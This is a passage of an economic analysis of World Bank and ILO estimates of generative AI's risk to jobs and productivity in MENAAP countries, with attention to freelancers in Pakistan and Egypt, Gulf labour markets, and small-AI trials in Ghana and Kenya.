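The Bank's figures most likely describe whole platforms, not just freelancers from the region. Clients usually post a job before they know which country the winning bidder will come from, so the value of posted jobs can't easily be broken down by workers' nationality. Pakistanis and Egyptians work in a market where demand for exposed skills has weakened, but their own losses could be larger if they did more writing and design than other freelancers, or smaller if clients with tighter budgets turned to cheaper workers.

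### How the figures compare with other studies

The best-known studies use data from the first months after ChatGPT appeared. In a study Brookings describes, Hui and colleagues (2024) followed the employment histories of freelancers on Upwork. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, compared automation-prone job posts with posts for manual-intensive work. It covered 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Teutloff and colleagues sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills, according to Complexity Science Hub's summary, *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*.

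| Study | Exposed work | Change relative to less exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Writing | Jobs per month −2%; monthly earnings −5% |
| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | Writing and coding | Job posts −21% |
| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | Image creation | Job posts −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Replaceable skills, such as writing and translation | Demand −20% to −50% |
| World Bank | Most replaceable skills | Job value −9.8%; new workers −12.1% |

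These results cannot be averaged, because each study measured something different. Many posts never lead to a hire, so posts can fall much faster than freelancers' completed jobs. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu also found that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid, so their total value would fall less than their number. The Bank's 9.8 percent is therefore compatible with their 21 percent.

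The evidence is most consistent for writing, where all three earlier studies found losses. Translation work also declined, and Hui and colleagues and Demirci's team both found declines in image work after the release of image generators. In Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Fabian Stephany of Oxford likewise identified translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design as the hardest hit.

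Coding is harder to judge because Demirci, Hannane and Zhu combined it with writing, so their 21 percent figure does not show how much coding alone fell. Clients also want new kinds of software, and Teutloff and colleagues found growing demand for work related to machine learning. The earliest data were collected when AI was much weaker than it is today, so they may understate the current threat to programmers.

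Workers may also respond to AI before their incomes fall. Knowledge at Wharton described a study of 312,143 freelancers in which total earnings and contracts on a platform held steady after ChatGPT's release, while established freelancers sent 51 to 62 percent fewer bids. If established freelancers also won fewer contracts, newer ones must have won more. That would be hard to reconcile with the fall in newcomers that the Bank reported, unless newcomers avoided the skills most exposed to AI.

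Newer data suggest that beginners are losing opportunities. Upwork postings fell by about 9 percent in 2025, with declines in 11 of 12 categories, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. The share of postings for entry-level projects fell from 15 percent to less than 9 percent. If both changes happened over the same year, the number of entry-level projects fell by at least 45 percent. The newspaper blames AI, but weak client demand or competition from other platforms could also explain a decline across nearly every category.

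Fewer small projects would particularly hurt graduates in Multan or Cairo who have no client reviews, because they need cheap, simple jobs to build a record. Experienced freelancers may not be protected either. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than others, with some signs that they fared worse.

### Whether Pakistan's freelancers are using AI themselves

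Pakistan has the most conversations of any MENAAP economy in the World Bank's data on Claude use. This is a total rather than a rate per person, so Pakistan's large population explains at least part of it. More unusually, Pakistan's use is concentrated in arts and media work, including graphic design, content creation and translation, rather than in software development.

The Bank suggests that the concentration of Pakistan's Claude use in arts and media could reflect the country's many freelancers, who sell these services abroad. The match between those services and the conversations supports this explanation. So does the contrast with other middle-income countries, where technology workers' tasks generally dominate Claude use, so Pakistan's income level alone wouldn't predict the concentration.

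But a student who asks Claude for a poster, or a shopkeeper who uses it to translate a letter, also adds to the arts and media count. Egypt is also among the top five suppliers of freelancers, so if freelancing explains Pakistan's pattern, Egypt's conversations should show some of the same concentration. The Bank could also check whether the pattern remains after removing personal use and coursework.

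Interviews elsewhere make the Bank's explanation more plausible. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI and describes their position as an "adoption bind". *From Producing to Validating* also found that freelancers readily use AI for client work and learning new skills, though they do not trust it as their main teacher.

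Using AI can raise a freelancer's hourly pay while lowering total income. Suppose a translator completes four jobs a month, each taking ten hours and paying $100. With AI, each job takes four hours, but clients know this and pay only $60. Hourly pay rises from $10 to $15, but monthly income falls from $400 to $240 unless the translator finds more jobs.

AI can also help Pakistanis and Egyptians win work that would otherwise go to freelancers in richer countries. *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) describes a study in which generative AI helped non-native English speakers compete with native speakers on digital platforms. The advantage may not last, since freelancers in countries such as Bangladesh and Kenya can use the same tools.

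Freelancers can also keep earning by taking on more specialised work. Stephany reports that freelancers who use AI-related skills earn around 40 percent more than comparable freelancers who don't. Pakistan may struggle to train enough people for this work. Faisal (2026), in *Pakistan's Digital Talent Falls Short of Rising Demand, World Bank Warns*, reports that the Bank found the country's supply of skilled workers weakest in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity, where employers' demand is strongest.

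### How household surveys can miss freelancers

The Bank's national percentage comes from employment data, which capture platform work poorly. Under international rules, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. But one household member often answers for everyone, and a parent may not think of a daughter's occasional design projects as a job. A teacher who translates in the evenings will usually count as a teacher, because occupation tables normally use a person's main job.

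Even when a survey includes a freelancer, the occupation code may be too broad to show what they do. The international classification has a separate four-digit code for translators, but at two digits it groups them with lawyers and social workers. This matters more for Egypt than for Pakistan, whose 2020 survey used four-digit codes.

Counting the freelancers missing from the labour force survey could raise Pakistan's share of jobs at risk without changing its place near the bottom. In the extreme case that the survey missed all 2.3 million freelancers and AI could do most of the work of half of them, the illustrative share would rise from 2.5 to 3.9 percent, still far below the region's upper limit. The true correction is probably much smaller, since the survey already counts many freelancers under another job.

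A more detailed survey would still miss an important difference between employees and freelancers in the same occupation. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, makes this criticism of broad exposure measures. A designer on the staff of a Lahore textile firm and one who sells logos on Upwork have the same occupation code and exposure score, but the staff designer is at risk when the firm adopts AI, while the freelancer is at risk as soon as clients in London or Chicago do.

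The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found that in South Asia, hiring slowed less after ChatGPT at local firms without foreign customers than at other firms, possibly because the local firms adopted AI more slowly. Slow adoption in Pakistan can delay the risk to an office clerk there, but not to a freelancer whose clients are abroad. To measure the two risks separately, a labour survey would have to record where people's clients are and whether they found them through a platform.

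## Other estimates and the evidence on actual job losses

Recent estimates of the share of jobs at risk from generative AI range from 0.4 percent in low-income countries to 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The World Bank's upper limit of about 10 percent for MENAAP falls between them. Some of this spread reflects differences in the work people do, but much of it comes from when researchers scored the tasks and where they set the threshold for counting a job as at risk.

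### How the October figure compares

In its *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI could automate 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones. Eleven months earlier, the ILO had published a much lower figure for the Arab states, 2.2 percent of employment, or around 1.2 million jobs.

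| Estimate | Countries | Index | Jobs counted as at risk | Share at risk | Augmentation potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, October 2026 | MENAAP | Probably ILO–NASK, 2025 | Probably Gradients 3 and 4 | About 0–10%, by country | 13–20%, by country |
| World Bank, August 2026 | High-income | Probably ILO–NASK, 2025 | Probably Gradients 3 and 4 | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| World Bank, August 2026 | Low- and middle-income | Probably ILO–NASK, 2025 | Probably Gradients 3 and 4 | 4.5% | 16.2% |
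| ILO, September 2025 | Arab states | Probably ILO, 2023 | High average task score, little variation | 2.2% | 14.6% |
| ILO, 2023 | High-income | ILO, 2023 | High average task score, little variation | 5.1% | 13.4% |
| ILO, 2023 | Low-income | ILO, 2023 | High average task score, little variation | 0.4% | 10.4% |

The ILO's 2.2 percent is an average for the Arab states, while the Bank's 10 percent is the highest value for any single country. The ILO's Arab states are the six Gulf monarchies plus Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Syria, Yemen and the Palestinian territories, so the average combines office workers in Dubai with farm workers in Yemen. It excludes Egypt, Pakistan and Afghanistan.

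The index matters more. On the ILO's 2023 scores, 5.1 percent of jobs in high-income countries were at high risk. Three years later, the World Bank's figure for the same income group was nearly three times as high, although office work in those countries had not tripled. The ILO's 2025 revision had updated the scores and dropped the "big unknown" category, which had kept many occupations with middling scores out of both headline percentages. Some of those occupations can now count as at risk.

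The ILO and the World Bank probably agree more about the region's jobs than their headline figures suggest. If the newer index raised every country's share of jobs at risk in the same proportion as it raised the rich-country average, the Arab states' share would be about 6 percent instead of 2.2 percent. This conversion is rough because the true proportion must vary by country, but a regional average of around 6 percent is easy to reconcile with a maximum of about 10 percent.

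The augmentation estimates vary less. The table's figures from 2025 and 2026 all lie between 13 and 20 percent, and even the ILO's 2023 figures for high-income and low-income countries were only three points apart.

The ILO estimates that 5.3 percent of women's jobs in the Arab states are at high risk, compared with 1.6 percent of men's. It attributes the gap to women being concentrated in administrative and routine work. The overall figure of 2.2 percent implies that women hold about 16 percent of all jobs but nearly two-fifths of those at high risk. Women also have more to gain, since AI could augment 22.7 percent of their jobs, compared with 13 percent of men's.

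The two sets of estimates differ on whether young workers face more risk. The ILO found about the same risk for young workers in the Arab states (2.0 percent) as for adults (2.3 percent). Gmyrek and colleagues found a large difference in upper-middle-income countries, where 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 face automation risk, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. The age bands may explain part of the disagreement. Workers under 25 often have jobs in shops and hotels, while a band that runs to 35 includes many graduates with office jobs.

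### Whether the UAE really falls below the rich-country average

The UAE's share of at most about 10 percent looks low for a rich country compared with the World Bank's 14.2 percent, but high compared with the ILO's older 5.1 percent. Shares can be compared fairly only if they use the same index, and the Bank probably used the 2025 index for both of its reports.

Gmyrek and colleagues' results by sex offer a way to check whether the gap is plausible. In high-income countries, about 17 percent of working women and 11 percent of working men face automation risk. In a workforce divided equally between the sexes, that comes to 14 percent, almost exactly the Bank's average. The UAE's workforce is mostly male. If women held one job in five there, the same rates would give:

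0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 11 = 12.2 percent

The small number of women in work would thus account for about two percentage points of the UAE's shortfall. The shortfall is probably real, because the country's many builders, drivers and labourers could easily account for the rest. The 11 percent figure for men is for countries where far fewer men do such work.

Two reasons for doubt remain. The Bank may have had to use a donor country's data to fill in the UAE's detailed occupations, as the March paper did. The estimate may also have a shorter horizon than the one published in August, because Gulf News' *UAE economy poised for ‘counterattack’ with 9.5% growth forecast in 2027* (2026) describes it as "near-term automation risk". If that phrase reflects a stricter cut-off and not just the journalist's wording, the UAE could be close to the rich-country average after all.

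Gmyrek and colleagues class Jordan as upper-middle-income, a group in which the rates are 10 percent for women and 6 percent for men. Women hold 16 percent of Jordanian jobs, so the same calculation gives 6.6 percent for Jordan. If Jordan's actual share is near the Bank's upper limit, it is well above what the country's income and the sex ratio of its workforce predict, while the UAE's share is below its own predicted level. That may be why the two countries top the ranking together.

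### Whether exposed workers have lost jobs

All these estimates describe what AI could do. Testing them requires comparing employment in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared, but most of the good data come from rich countries.

Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported the best-known decline in employment in occupations exposed to AI in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used payroll records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers, to track monthly employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no comparable fall.

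The economists also controlled for what was happening at each firm, so the result depends on firms treating their exposed and unexposed young workers differently. A company that cut both groups equally because its sales fell would not produce it. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, the adjustment came mainly through fewer jobs, with little change in wages, and it was stronger in occupations where AI tends to automate work than in those where it tends to augment it. This difference gives some support to the distinction behind the Bank's two percentages.

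The job losses may have causes other than AI, because ChatGPT appeared just as American technology companies were ending a hiring boom and interest rates were rising. Controlling for each firm accounts for general staff cuts, but it can't rule out that many firms decided at the same time to stop training junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no measurable change in the earnings or recorded hours of Danish workers who used chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average. The estimates rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent.

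The two results can both be right. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is a good way to detect whether users earn less or work fewer hours, but a poor way to detect a fall in hiring. Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones, and the Danish data end in 2024, when chatbots could draft a letter but were bad at completing a long task alone. The studies suggest that employers first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, with little effect on existing staff.

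Poorer countries may see larger effects where their workers sell directly to foreign clients. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2025), cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, examines one of the largest online labour marketplaces, where most buyers are in rich countries and most sellers are in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39 percent and the total value of contracts by 48 percent. If both figures cover the same contracts, the average value per position fell by about 15 percent. A relatively small group of workers moved into more complex and better-paid tasks.

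This fall is much steeper than the World Bank's 9.8 percent for the most replaceable freelance skills, a figure that excludes any decline across the whole market.

Even the American result would be hard to see in a country's total employment. Suppose 10 percent of jobs in the UAE are at risk and workers in their early twenties hold one in eight of those jobs. A 13 percent fall in employment among those young workers would remove 0.16 percent of all jobs. If the fall spread to workers of every age in the at-risk occupations, it would remove 1.3 percent. Exposure seems to predict fairly well which workers lose openings first, but not how many jobs will be lost.

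### Evidence from the region, and how the war hides it

Nearer the region, reports of AI job losses mostly come from companies, and it is often unclear whether AI took over anyone's work. The Indian Express reported that Oracle, an American software firm, cut roughly 11,000 to 12,000 jobs in India in April 2026, almost half its staff there, during a global restructuring while it was spending billions of dollars on AI. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, has said that money for new employees is going to AI and data centres instead, partly because servers and memory chips have become so expensive.

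If Vembu is right, some of these jobs disappeared because companies needed the money for AI, whether or not AI could do the work. An exposure index does not help predict such losses, because a company short of cash might cut its testers, canteen staff or sales office.

Most published figures in MENAAP are totals, which are too broad to show an effect of AI, as in Jordan. The UAE has more detailed records. Private employers there pay wages through an electronic system that the government monitors, and work permits record each migrant's occupation. Researchers with access to both could repeat the American study for clerks in Dubai and also count those who left the country after losing their jobs.

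Any UAE employment data from 2026 would be hard to interpret. Gulf News reports that the World Bank expects the UAE economy to shrink by 1.6 percent this year and grow by 9.5 percent in 2027. Abdullah bin Touq Al Marri, the economy minister, attributed the size of the rebound to output moving from one year into the next. Swings that large would hide an effect of AI on employment of 1 percent or less.

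Comparing exposed with unexposed workers, as the freelance studies do, would not isolate AI's effect, because the war may not have hit both groups equally. Airlines, hotels and trading companies employ many clerks and lost business when the Strait of Hormuz closed, so clerical jobs could fall sharply even if AI had no effect. Builders are a poor comparison group because the slump has hit construction too. If clerks and builders both lost 5 percent of their jobs, the comparison would show no effect from AI, even if AI had caused half of the clerks' losses and the war had caused all of the builders' losses.

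Hiring during the recovery may be better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than the wartime layoffs. If a Gulf property company dismissed 20 builders and 10 clerks during the war, then rehired all 20 builders but only six clerks in 2027, software might be doing the work of the other four. Firms often put off reorganising their offices while business is good, and reorganising is easier after a crisis has already forced layoffs.

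Qatar could provide an unusually clear test of whether the war explains a fall in clerical jobs. The World Bank forecasts that Qatar's economy will shrink by 20.9 percent in 2026 and grow by 26.7 percent in 2027, which would return output almost exactly to its 2025 level. If Qatar then produced as much as before with noticeably fewer clerks, the war would be a weaker explanation for the difference. It could still explain some of it, because gas makes up much of Qatar's output but employs few people, so output could recover without jobs recovering, and some migrants who left may not have come back.

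The main published criticism of the October update also concerns the war. Muhammad Abu Rumman, a political scientist at the University of Jordan, argues in Egypt Window's *الفاتورة المؤجّلة* (2026) that the Bank accurately describes how the war shook the region's economies but doesn't ask what the shock will do to its societies. This is a valid point about employment, since a clerk in Amman who loses her job to a slump is no better off than one who loses it to software, but it doesn't help determine whether the 10 percent estimate is right.

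### The case that the estimate is too low

The task scores date from 2025, when people mostly used AI by typing a question and reading the answer. The World Bank writes that AI has since moved from generating content to carrying out complex tasks autonomously. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that was about an hour. By November 2026 METR was reporting up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

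If AI can now complete tasks this long, some occupations belong in higher gradients. An office manager who drafts letters, chases suppliers and reconciles accounts was hard to replace when AI could only draft the letters, but would be easier to replace if it can do all three. If a quarter of the jobs the Bank counts as having augmentation potential moved into the at-risk group, the share of jobs at risk of substitution would rise by 3 to 5 percentage points in each country.

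METR's results don't apply neatly to work in a ministry in Amman. Its tasks are largely software tasks, the longest ones have answers that a computer can check, and a 50% success rate is too low for work such as payroll. Still, models are clearly improving, and a new round of scoring would almost certainly give the Bank a higher figure.

AI could also spread quickly. The World Bank says steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Using a chatbot is very different from replacing workers with AI, but employers who want to try the technology no longer have to wait for it to reach their country.

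According to Gmyrek and colleagues, 13.2 percent of employed university graduates in low-income countries face automation risk, and 72 percent of those at risk already have internet access. A lack of internet access therefore protects only a minority of them.

The estimate also leaves out office jobs that Pakistan and other poorer countries may never create. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) reports that, according to the *World Development Report*, AI currently poses low risks to employment in developing countries but could eventually eliminate many of the middle-class jobs through which people move up. Gmyrek and colleagues call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it with premature deindustrialisation, in which countries lose factory work before they have had much of it.

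A hypothetical country has 1,000 workers, 20 of them clerks. Such countries normally add office jobs as they grow richer, so without AI this one might have 70 clerks in twenty years. If AI does the extra work instead, the number of clerks stays at 20. The country's substitution risk never rises above 2 percent, and the data don't show the 50 jobs that were never created.

Factory jobs could be at risk in a similar way. In *From predictions to practice*, the World Bank's economists worry that if AI raises productivity mainly in rich countries, companies may bring labour-intensive production home. Generative AI can't do the job of a garment worker in Faisalabad, but the worker could still lose that job if a highly automated factory in Europe became cheaper. This is more speculative than the threat to call centres because it depends on robots as well as software.

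### The case that it is too high

Employers replace people with software when it saves money, and in poor countries it often doesn't. Suppose that software costs $40 a month for each clerk it replaces, checking it takes a quarter of a clerk's time, and installing it costs $2,000 per clerk. These costs are invented, but the first wage is about what the average employee earns in Pakistan.

| | Clerk in Karachi | Clerk in Dubai |
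|---|---|---|
| Monthly wage saved | $140 | $1,400 |
| Software | $40 | $40 |
| Checking | $35 | $350 |
| Net monthly saving | $65 | $1,010 |
| Time to recover $2,000 | 31 months | 2 months |

Both clerks do the same job and have the same exposure score. The Dubai employer recovers the cost by the spring, while the Karachi employer waits two and a half years and may reasonably expect a cheaper product before then. Lower software prices would have a limited effect, because installation and checking make up most of the cost. Cost is therefore a strong reason to discount the estimate for Pakistan and Afghanistan, a weaker one for Jordan, and hardly a reason for the UAE.

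Slow adoption supports the same conclusion, as does the task adjustment for offices that still work on paper. The World Bank also expects AI's effect on productivity to come slowly where electricity, skills and local data are scarce.

AI also creates work. According to Business Today's *India’s white collar workforce faces a different AI risk*, the *World Development Report* found that the share of online job postings that mention AI skills has risen sharply since 2023, including in posts for software developers and systems analysts. But in the first half of 2025, that share was more than five times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones.

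In 2024 the UAE had a net gain of about four AI-skilled workers for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, after a net loss in 2019. At that rate, a country with a million members would gain 400 people. This is a respectable gain for the technology industry but small compared with the number of clerks in Dubai, few of whom could move into such jobs without long retraining.

The ILO has tried to add up job losses and gains for the Arab states. With Cambridge Econometrics, a British consultancy, it modelled two scenarios up to 2035 and compared each with a business-as-usual baseline. In the first, at least 90 percent of people have broadband by 2030. The second adds AI to the same broadband access. The model removes jobs in automatable occupations at an even pace from 2024 to 2035, raises productivity in occupations that AI can assist, and adds demand for labour in industries where more than 60 percent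 of workers routinely use computers.

| Change from baseline | 2024 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, broadband only | +72,800 | +150,600 | +185,900 |
| Jobs, broadband and AI | −4,600 | +37,000 | +118,400 |
| GDP, broadband only | +$2.6 billion | +$4.1 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| GDP, broadband and AI | +$2.2 billion | +$11.6 billion | +$14.1 billion |

The ILO presents the second future as a net gain of about 118,000 jobs by 2035, after early losses that begin to reverse in 2028, but all of that gain comes from broadband. The second future includes the first, so the difference between them roughly shows AI's effect in the model, which is $9.5 billion more output in 2035 and 67,500 fewer jobs.

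The ILO warns against concluding that broadband alone is enough, because countries that reject AI could fall behind their competitors. That is a fair warning about policy, but it doesn't change the calculated job loss, which is only about 0.1 percent of employment in the Arab states. This is far less than the 1.2 million jobs the ILO counts as at high risk, because in the model, higher output and new investment create jobs elsewhere.

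Both sides of the dispute can find fault with these results. The model bases its job losses on the 2023 index, which classed far fewer occupations as automatable than the current one, so an updated model would probably project more losses. The job gains depend on investment. For Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the model uses the large AI budgets those governments had announced before the war. For countries outside the Gulf, including Syria and Yemen, it assumes spending at half the Gulf's rate relative to GDP.

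The Economic Research Forum column *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA* questions the practice of counting jobs that AI might replace. It argues that the greater danger is a split labour market, in which countries able to invest in infrastructure and skills pull ahead while others struggle to keep up. On that view, Afghanistan's place at the bottom of the Bank's ranking is a bad sign, whatever the exact percentage.

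## What limits the productivity gains

The World Bank counts more jobs that AI could assist (13 to 20 percent) than jobs it could replace. But the actual gain depends on how many workers in those jobs use AI and how much more each of them then produces. If every job produces about the same amount:

productivity gain = share of jobs AI could assist × share of those workers who use it × gain per user

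Suppose 20 percent of a country's jobs are in this group, and AI makes each user 10 percent more productive. Output per worker across the country rises by 2 percent if everyone in those jobs uses AI, and by 0.5 percent if only a quarter do.

Cloud services have made powerful AI tools cheaper and easier to get, so access is no longer the main difficulty, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Firms and governments still need reliable infrastructure, organised data and people who can use the tools. In India, about 23 percent of formal firms report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses.

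### Firms that seldom invest

The Bank regards weak private firms as a major reason why AI may spread slowly in MENAAP. allAfrica and BOL News reported these figures from the October update:

| Share of firms that | MENAAP | Other emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new product or service in the past three years | 16% | 29% |
| Invested in physical capital | 24% | 37% |
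| Offered formal training | 19% | 30% |

The conditions these figures describe affect whether a firm would benefit from AI, though none of the figures measures AI use. A wholesaler in Cairo who keeps stock records in a ledger must buy computers and enter the records before using a forecasting tool. The staff then have to learn when to trust the forecasts. If the tool saves them time, the firm gains most when it has new work for them. A firm that sells the same goods to the same customers may instead employ fewer people.

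Low levels of training could hold back the use of AI to assist workers more than its use to replace them. An employer can install software that replaces an invoice clerk without teaching the clerk anything, but an accountant who works with AI has to be able to spot its mistakes. If so, fewer jobs would be helped for each one lost than the Bank's percentages suggest.

The figures probably come from the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which cover formal private firms with at least five employees. If so, they leave out the small informal businesses where most Pakistanis work, which probably invest even less. The figures also don't prove that low investment causes slow adoption, since political instability could cause both.

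In the region's middle-income economies, 49 percent of firms call corruption and political instability major constraints. The share is 41 percent in its low-income economies, perhaps because firms there have more pressing problems, such as power cuts. Instability matters most for investments that pay off slowly. A Karachi employer who needs more than two years to recover the cost of an AI system may not buy it if a new government could change the tax rules or import duties before then.

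### State-owned enterprises

State-owned enterprises produce an estimated 20 to 50 percent of value added (sales minus the goods and services bought in) across the region. The Bank argues that they stifle competition and give private firms less reason to innovate. Suppose a private haulier could cut its costs by 5 percent by using AI to plan routes. If a state-owned rival keeps the port contracts whatever it charges, the haulier would win few new customers by lowering its price, so it may not adopt the AI.

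Managers in state enterprises may also have little to gain from raising productivity. In Pakistan, many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in government and public enterprises, where an office that processes permits faster doesn't necessarily get a bigger budget.

State ownership does not always prevent AI adoption. The Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the UAE's Falcon language models, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. The UAE also uses AI more than its income would predict. Governments in the region often run industrial policy through state companies and sovereign wealth funds, with mixed results, according to the World Bank's *Conflict Hits MENAAP Economies, Underscoring Need for Action to Boost Resilience* (2026). A government with enough money and a few good engineers can build a data centre, but getting thousands of private firms to reorganise their work is harder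 and probably depends more on competition.

### Electricity, broadband and language

In 2025 only 23 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94 percent in high-income countries, according to allAfrica's *Accès aux technologies et création d'emplois* (2026). Many people who live within reach of a network can't afford a smartphone or a data plan. The Gulf has few such problems. Its 5G coverage exceeded 90 percent, according to a World Bank report described in The National's *Gulf states must fast-track AI and reforms to sustain growth* (2025).

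Power cuts reduce the productivity gains from AI by more than the lost hours alone would. If an office in Sanaa can use an AI tool for only half the day, it has to keep its paper system for the other half. Staff must then copy records from one to the other, so the tool may save no time at all.

The World Bank rates Pakistan as strong on digital infrastructure for its income level but weak on innovation and economic integration. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have the most data centres in the region, although the two Gulf states lead in capacity. More digital infrastructure would therefore probably raise productivity less in Pakistan than in Afghanistan.

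Language is an obstacle even where the internet connection is good. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, reported that a lack of Arabic-trained models could keep the region from benefiting fully from AI. Language models learn from large amounts of text, and much online text is in English. A farmer near Asyut who describes a diseased plant in Egyptian dialect may get worse advice than one who writes in English, and will find it harder to notice that the advice is poor.

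Arabic models include Jais from the UAE and ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, and the leading general models also handle standard written Arabic. Models are probably weaker in spoken dialects and in languages such as Pashto, which have much less digital text. This particularly affects small AI, because the people it is meant for are the least likely to know English.

### Regulation

AI readiness in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan lags most in regulation and institutional capacity, according to BOL News. The region's economies have less adaptable laws, weaker enforcement and less accountability than others at their income level. A hospital in Amman may hesitate to use an AI diagnostic tool if nobody knows who is liable for a wrong answer. A bank may avoid a cloud service if it can't tell whether the law allows it to send customers' records abroad.

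The *World Development Report 2026* advises governments to start with voluntary standards for each sector and legislate later, according to allAfrica's *La Banque mondiale voit une chance historique pour les pays en développement*. This avoids fixing rules for technology that may soon change, and lets ministries with few specialists borrow existing standards. But voluntary standards don't settle who pays when a patient is harmed. Where weak enforcement is the obstacle, hospitals and banks may still need a law before they adopt AI.

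### Talent and money in the Gulf

Only two MENAAP economies, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, rank among the world's 25 leading countries both in developing AI models and in supercomputing. On Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Index, the UAE was 32nd in 2017 and had climbed to 8th by 2024, Khaleej Times reported. These rankings measure the ability to build AI rather than to use it well, and an accountant in Dubai might gain just as much from an American model as from the UAE's Falcon.

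In 2025 the two countries also had some of the world's highest net inflows of AI professionals relative to LinkedIn membership. Gulf News reported that the Bank partly credits long-term residency for the UAE's success. But Pakistan loses 263 highly skilled digital workers for every 100 who move there, according to a World Bank report described in Arab News' *Pakistan IT sector seeks government support*. The ratio doesn't measure what share of Pakistan's programmers have left, and it could be high partly because few foreigners move there. Still, Pakistanis make up 11.9 percent of Saudi Arabia's high-skilled inflow, a large share for one country.

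The departures also affect those who stay. Shoaib Khan, who chairs the Pakistan Software Houses Association, says universities now admit more than 100,000 computer science students while experienced instructors leave for better-paid jobs in the Gulf and elsewhere. Losing one lecturer may leave hundreds of students with a weaker teacher.

This migration may not be a loss for the region as a whole. An engineer from Lahore may produce more in Abu Dhabi, where computing is plentiful, and send money home. But most of the extra output counts towards the UAE's GDP, and Pakistani firms lose the engineer.

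### What Pakistan has planned and delivered

Pakistan plans a $1 billion AI programme through 2030. It would support shared graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models), a national multilingual model, 1,000 PhD scholarships and training for a million professionals outside IT. Over five years, that averages $200 million a year, or less than $3 a year per worker.

The government also aims to train 200,000 people a year in AI, the largest annual target in any of the national strategies the Bank examined, according to BolNews. But at that rate it would take almost 39 years to train one in ten of Pakistan's current workers.

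Pakistan has delivered much less so far. Neither BOL News nor Arab News reported how much of the $1 billion the government has budgeted or spent. In July 2025 the IT ministry partnered with Meta and others to train more than 1,000 non-technical lecturers and certify up to 500 technical instructors in AI. Two months later the government launched a programme to set up industry hubs and skills certificates. Arab News did not report how many people had completed either scheme. The clearest result is a national skills test that more than 33,000 computing students took in April 2026. The test provides no training, though universities can use it to see where their graduates fall short.

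### Small AI and two African trials

The World Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing AI tools first, adapt them to local needs, and only later try to develop advanced AI. Small AI is part of the first two steps. *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) gives examples such as handheld devices that screen for tuberculosis without constant broadband. It also reports that simple AI tutors have produced learning gains comparable to an extra year of schooling, but it does not name a trial.

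*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel et al., 2024) studied about 1,000 pupils at 11 schools in Ghana. Some of the schools gave pupils two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor that works over WhatsApp on basic phones. After eight months, these pupils' scores had improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of pupils in the other schools, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. But the sessions came on top of normal lessons, so an extra hour of maths a week with a worksheet might have produced some of the same gain. With only 11 schools, one unusually good head teacher could also affect the result.

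A trial in Kenya found that small AI did not raise business income on average. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 640 small-business owners either an AI adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 percent from the AI, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so a newer model might give better advice on hard problems. Still, the trial is a warning for Pakistan, which is also a lower-middle-income country with many small traders. Shopkeepers there may lose money by following an AI's advice, even if their jobs are ones that AI could assist.

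Small AI could also help people outside the Bank's 13 to 20 percent, probably including most farmers. A correct diagnosis of a crop disease could save a harvest, even if it takes the farmer two minutes and changes nothing else about the job.

### Shared computing and private sector reform

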